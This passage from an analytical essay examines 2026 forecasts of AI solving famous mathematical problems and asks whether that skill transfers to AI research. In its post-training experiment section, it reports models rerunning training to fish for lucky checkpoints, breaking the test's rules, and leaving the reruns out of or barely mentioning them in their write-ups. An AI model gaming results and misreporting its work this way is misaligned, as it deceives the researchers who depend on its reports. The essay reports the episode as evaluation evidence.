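The wording of a question can also delay its answer by years. In August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was August 2035, based on only 18 forecasters. That question requires the AI to work independently and a refereed journal to publish the proof. Official recognition is slow too, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on 3 December that nobody had yet claimed a prize for the new solutions. Forecasters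 who expected a proof in 2035 were wrong, but those who were predicting a journal's decision can't be judged by when the proof came.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters' failure to expect the Riemann proof is harder to blame on bad luck, because by November they had seen the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's October release. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in past tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

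Just before Levent Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for the hypothesis was 2035. Mowshowitz says it had been in the 2040s as recently as July, so forecasters had moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. He adds that many Metaculus users don't update their predictions. If asked again, they would probably have given a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

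AI forecast this worse than the crowd did. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A median date of 2035 implies about 0.9% for 40 days if the chance is constant, which is 18 times Claude's estimate and above its 0.5% limit. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was to overlook why someone might ask. People rarely ask about a 40-day window for a 167-year-old problem unless something has happened.

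These misses aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability in the summer of 2026 would have been wrong each time. People are also more likely to quote a forecast after it fails badly. But the autumn forecasts show that even after two large surprises, people who forecast regularly expected the next result to come much later than it did.

### What mathematicians predicted

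In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt gave a 15% chance that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. He expected mathematicians and AI together to solve at most one Millennium problem in that time, and AI to solve none on its own.

The first prediction was a probability of 15%, and a proof of the hypothesis in 2026 would not necessarily make that unreasonable. The second was wrong, since two problems were solved within eleven months. Whether the third was right depends on what "autonomously" means. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, so it doesn't count. OpenAI's staff directed the Navier–Stokes agents, but Daily Baltic reports that the mathematicians involved did not contribute as subject experts.

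Litt also bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at odds of 3 to 1, that by early 2030 AI would not be able to write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* on its own. The AI had to do this repeatedly, so one lucky counterexample to a major conjecture would not have been enough. Each paper also had to cost around $100,000, their estimate of what such a paper costs when a person writes it. The odds imply a 25% chance of losing, which Litt in January thought was "a little bit low". According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he had conceded by August, more than three years before the deadline and a month before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

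He was cautious because of what he had seen models do. They were good at inequalities, where writing code helps, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a similar published result and added a step or two. He had perhaps never got a useful idea from a model about a deep open problem. He thought the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. He would not have been surprised to see them produce high-quality mathematics once they could handle software projects of that length.

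The mathematics came before models could do six-month software tasks. OpenAI had already announced the unit distance proof when Wiblin (2026) said in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. One explanation is that the time a person needs is a poor guide to the time a model needs, as the low cost of most October results also suggests. Litt had said in the same interview that he didn't much like human solving time as a measure of difficulty.

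Litt was better at predicting what a solution would look like. He thought the Riemann hypothesis had the clearest route to a proof of any Millennium problem, because mathematicians had already proved a version of it for curves. Alpöge and Claude later started from that simpler setting, but they adapted Sergei Stepanov's argument, while Litt had expected a proof like André Weil's.

Litt also said the search for an M23 polynomial mainly lacked attention. He was sure the problem would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its $200 million annual mathematics budget on it. A team of mathematicians working with AI found such a polynomial seven months later.

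By the summer, mathematicians disagreed about what would come next. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Many expected AI to keep complementing their work, and several doubted it would be good at building theories. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that people would supply new ideas and frameworks while AI worked out technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, another new medalist, was confident that AI would "very shortly" be far better than professional mathematicians at what they now do, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

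Tsimerman pointed out that skeptics had been wrong before, first in saying that AI would never do mathematics and then in saying it would never do research. The autumn's results fit his view better than the more cautious ones, but they didn't refute Deng, who had allowed for stronger AI by adding that people would redefine what counts as a technical detail. That makes his forecast hard to test, because people can call almost any solution technical once a model has found it.

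At the same congress, Tao said that mathematics was "very, very close" to a major result that would be proved and verified without anyone being able to explain it. Four months later, Lean certified 17 million lines that no human yet understood. Tao had predicted this kind of event, though he thought the Riemann hypothesis itself might remain unsolved until 2050.

### How general AI forecasts moved

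In 2026, forecasters also began to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but they mostly gave other reasons. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular updates, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. At first, the scenario looked too fast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75%.

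| When | Forecaster | Change | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Wiblin | AGI about one year sooner | Useful AI agents, company revenue, faster research at Anthropic |
| August | AI Futures Project | Slightly sooner | Programmers' speed-up from AI, revenue, length of coding tasks |
| November | AI Futures Project | AI that replaces human AI researchers likely in 2027 | Estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |

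An earlier update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also shortened its timelines. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The August update appeared after OpenAI's ten results, but AI Futures Project used three methods to predict when the automated coder would arrive, all based on programming or revenue. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because the three methods gave similar dates.

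The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. By this measure, AI progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029, and now all the authors thought it likely in 2027.

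They call the METR report their biggest source of evidence. Their simpler forecasts extrapolate how well models judge which experiments to run, the speed-up that staff report, the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI performs, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mathematics affects the forecasts at most through the benchmarks in that index. The update came five weeks after OpenAI's October release and ten days before the Riemann proof.

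Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considered the mathematics and decided not to change his forecast. He called the unit distance result ambiguous, partly because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing it had spent on open problems. He also assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics anyway, since companies train models on it and computers can check the answers. A year or two earlier, he had thought that a renaissance in AI mathematics might be near. In July, four weeks before OpenAI announced its ten results, he was a little surprised that it hadn't arrived.

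Wiblin's reasoning is sound for anyone who expected AI to do this well, because an expected result is weak evidence. It is less convincing for people who, in the autumn, gave another Millennium solution by December only a 10% chance. They were surprised, and should at least revise whatever belief about AI led them to 10%. Their surprise doesn't settle how much they should revise their beliefs about AI outside mathematics. Wiblin said he would pay more attention to whether AI could run a café or a bookstore.

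### P versus NP

Forecasters now disagree most sharply about P versus NP, which was still open in early December. The traders who put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50% also put the chance of one before the end of 2026, then 37 days away, at 16%. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high, though not impossible, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe that P and NP are different, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. In a 25 November blog post about that week's results, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far away. Fortnow, in his December post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, wrote that he sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

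Fortnow's argument would have been stronger a year ago. In January, Litt said that people didn't know which new ideas the Riemann hypothesis needed, and a proof came ten months later. The lack of a visible approach is now weaker evidence of how long a problem will stay unsolved, because models have repeatedly found approaches that specialists hadn't seen. But VP ≠ VNP was the more approachable relative of P ≠ NP, and nobody has shown how to get from one to the other.

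The history of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports both of them. When Weil proved the version for curves in the 1940s, people expected the full hypothesis to follow soon, as Litt recalled in his Epoch AI interview, but it took about eighty years. The eventual proof did start from Weil's version, though, and its last stage took less than six weeks, according to Alpöge's timeline. Some traders have bet on a proof of P ≠ NP in 2026. The proof of VP ≠ VNP may give mathematicians a similar starting point for that problem, but it is too early to know whether AI can use it.

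## Does progress in mathematics predict progress in other research?

Many forecasters care about AI solutions to open problems mainly because the solutions may help predict when AI will do research in other fields. They care most about AI research, since AI systems that improve their successors could speed up everything else. They disagree about how well progress in mathematics predicts progress in other fields. OpenAI presented the unit distance proof as a sign that its models would be useful in biology and physics. Rob Wiblin left his forecast unchanged after the same proof, partly because he expected AI to excel at mathematics regardless of how it did elsewhere.

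### Why the skills might carry over

People who expect progress in mathematics to carry over to other research point out that general-purpose models produced most of the results. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5 also write software and answer everyday questions, and OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance proof as general-purpose. Google built AlphaProof specifically for mathematics, so its Olympiad successes in 2024 were little evidence of what AI could do in other fields.

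Writing a long proof also takes skills that researchers need in every field. The model has to split a problem into parts, keep track of what it has established, and change approach when it reaches a dead end, all without making a mistake that invalidates the rest. A biologist planning a series of experiments does much the same. If training on mathematics strengthens these skills, models should also get better at other long tasks.

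Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this when it combines them into a single number, which would mean little if models improved at some kinds of task but not others.

### Why mathematics might be a special case

Skeptics reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well. Lean can check a proof exactly, a failed attempt uses only computing time, nobody has to run an experiment, and each problem has a precise definition of what counts as an answer.

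These features help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a checker accepts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that this method has driven the gains in mathematics and coding. The method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

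Proof checkers also help with search. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. It then has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and Lean will identify the correct proof. If an expert instead needs two days to check each attempt, finding the correct one could take 200 working days, and the expert might approve a bad one first. In an experimental science, each try also uses up equipment and time.

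If the skills that models use in mathematics carry over to other research, models should improve at both at about the same time. If mathematics is a special case, the same model should do worse on research with vaguer goals and slower feedback.

### Scores in mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led one and Claude Fable 5.1 led the other, so a forecaster who assumed that the best model at mathematics was also the best at software would have been wrong. This is modest evidence against complete transfer, but a single general ability could still explain most of the gap between either model and a model from 2024.

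That the scores rise together is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two abilities that grow over time will be correlated, as a child's height and vocabulary are. A better test would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those that are unusually good at mathematics are also unusually good at other research. Software is also a poor stand-in for other research because a computer can test a program automatically, so even a perfect correlation between the two indices would reveal little about work that has no automatic test.

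A model that contributes to research mathematics can still fall short at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included the two models at the top of the Capabilities Index, one of which, GPT-6.2 Astra, supplied the main ideas for November's minimum spanning tree result.

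### AI research with a score to maximize

The best evidence for transfer comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. Its eight tasks were drawn from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and each had a numerical score to maximize. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so the comparison didn't depend on the tested models' programming skill.

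At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

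The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that. People who expect transfer would predict this, since a research skill outside mathematics improved rapidly in the same year that AI began to solve famous problems. But if one ignores computing and compares only the final scores, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

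TasteVal tasks also share some of the advantages of mathematics, because scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes. To test how much access to scoring matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts always had access to the scores.

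If the drops are real, they matter less to a forecast than their size suggests. Both models lost roughly half of their efficiency or a little more, so vaguer goals may lower performance without slowing its growth. If efficiency doubles every three months, models would make up the loss in three or four months.

Figures from inside OpenAI cover real work instead of set tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. That gap fits poorly with a simple version of the skeptics' argument, because code is among the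 easiest things to test automatically.

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise because the agents improve or because people learn which tasks to give them. The success rate can also understate progress if people start delegating harder tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did.

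Faster AI progress at Anthropic also suggests that AI can already help with much of this research. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but the estimate is rough, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He reports a similar doubling in Anthropic's progress on the Capabilities Index, but that index is based mostly on tests with known answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which parts of research AI sped up.

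### Inventing a method and writing a paper

Models did much worse when they had to produce the central idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better technique for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

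On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Its technique slowed training, and after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Lean would reject a bad proof however well a model presented it, but here people had to check every result.

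GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method. Astra scored best by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. A mathematical idea is easy to try on paper, but a training method may fail because of a bad setting or a bug, so an agent has to work out whether the idea or its own execution was at fault.

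In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the numerical target as well. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write a publishable paper on each question, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers.

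The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to fail for lack of creativity and judgment, the same weaknesses the authors later criticized. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered one question thought the agents would get stuck on technical errors, but the agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering.

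The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors', but abandoned them too soon, after tests too small to show whether they were right. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and committed to an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

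### How much these failures prove

Claude Fable 5's results may exaggerate the contrast between mathematics and machine learning. The model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and solved five of OpenAI's ten August problems, but it could not improve a training method. People know about the Jacobian result because it succeeded, and Fable 5 solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures on the fixed list. The training method was also only one problem, and a model that fails at it might still solve a fair share of other machine-learning problems.

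First Proof is a closer match for these studies because it also used research questions whose answers people had found but not yet published. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five of First Proof's ten problems. If agents could answer machine-learning questions 45% of the time, they would still fail all three questions above about one time in six, so three failures can't rule out a success rate similar to that in mathematics.

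The low scores make such a high rate less likely, because both papers fell well short. But First Proof asked for proofs of a few pages, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole paper. The models also predate much of the autumn's progress. The evidence suggests that in mid-2026 AI lagged further behind people in open-ended AI research than in mathematics, but it doesn't establish how large the difference was or whether it is shrinking.

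### Choosing a question

Solving a given problem is only one part of research, and this is the biggest weakness in the case for transfer from mathematics to other fields. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one. A proof of a famous conjecture is evidence about only some of those tasks, because someone else had already decided the question was worth answering.

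People chose almost all the famous targets in mathematics. Claude's August result on the zeta zeros is a partial exception, because its user had asked for something else. But number theorists had been working on that bound for decades, so Claude didn't have to work out what would interest them. OpenAI made choosing less important in October by trying about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. This works when each attempt takes few resources and earlier researchers have left long lists of good questions.

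Outside mathematics, a few tests measure how well models judge which research is worth doing. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asks models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. It estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Guessing would score 50%. The model clearly falls short of human researchers, but even experts find these choices hard, so developers have no reliable set of answers to train a model on.

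In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests of skills that matter for AI research. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a harder test than picking the better of two proposals, because the model has to come up with a worthwhile idea itself.

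Scientists seem to divide work with AI in a similar way. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked AI to suggest what to investigate when they were exploring broad directions, but for a specific research question they typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. This may reflect what they enjoy or trust as much as what the models can do.

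### Building a theory and judging a result

The mathematical evidence on theory-building is thin, since most of the proofs that people have studied combine existing methods.

AI research shows a similar pattern. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by how original they were. Most of the more efficient runs combined known components, and none of the 540 contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent one either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently didn't require anything more original, so these results are evidence that skill at combining methods carries over from mathematics, but almost no evidence about building new theory.

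The fields differ most in how results are judged. In mathematics, Lean checks whether a proof is correct, and people can judge its importance afterwards. In an experiment, someone has to decide whether an improvement is real or due to chance. The best human experts in TasteVal measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check whether a gain was real.

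Models are also improving slowly at predicting how an experiment will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with a naive forecast that the next score would equal the last one. The best models had closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the error that noise makes unavoidable, but on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

AI reviewers might make up for the lack of an exact checker. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they noticed many of the same flaws as the human authors, though they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If AI can recognize bad research better than it can avoid producing it, a company could use those judgments to train models to do better research, much as it uses proof checkers to train them to do better mathematics. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers could recognize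 a good one. A model trained on an unreliable reviewer's judgments might learn only to write more persuasive papers.

### Which forecasts mathematics supports

| Forecast | Support from the mathematical record | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI will solve many more precisely stated open problems | Direct | Which problems, and how soon |
| AI will prove that software meets a precise specification | Fairly direct, since Lean can check such proofs | Whether the specification describes what people want |
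| AI will beat experts at improving a given score in AI research | Indirect; TasteVal is better evidence | Whether small experiments resemble large ones |
| AI will run whole AI research projects | Weak | Choosing questions and judging unclear results |
| AI will speed up laboratory science as much as mathematics | Weak | The time and cost of experiments |

Liao and colleagues note that even large gains in solving problems that have already been posed may speed up a whole field only moderately. Suppose that choosing questions, waiting for experiments and judging results take up 30% of the time on a project, and AI makes the other 70% ten times as fast. The project then takes 30% + 7% = 37% of its former time, which makes it 2.7 times as fast. Even if the 70% took no time, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast. A forecaster who expects a larger speedup would need to explain how AI will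 shorten the remaining 30%.

This assumption can shift forecasts by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment about experiments improves as fast in a leading company's largest projects as in small tasks with quick, clear scores.

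Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. A larger study could distinguish between the two views, especially if it used the models that did well in mathematics in the autumn. Suppose transfer implies a 40% chance of acceptance for each paper, close to the success rate of public models on First Proof in June, and the skeptics' view implies 5%. If the original authors accepted three papers out of ten, the likelihood ratio would favor transfer by about 20 to 1. If they accepted none, it would favor the skeptics' view by about 100 to 1.
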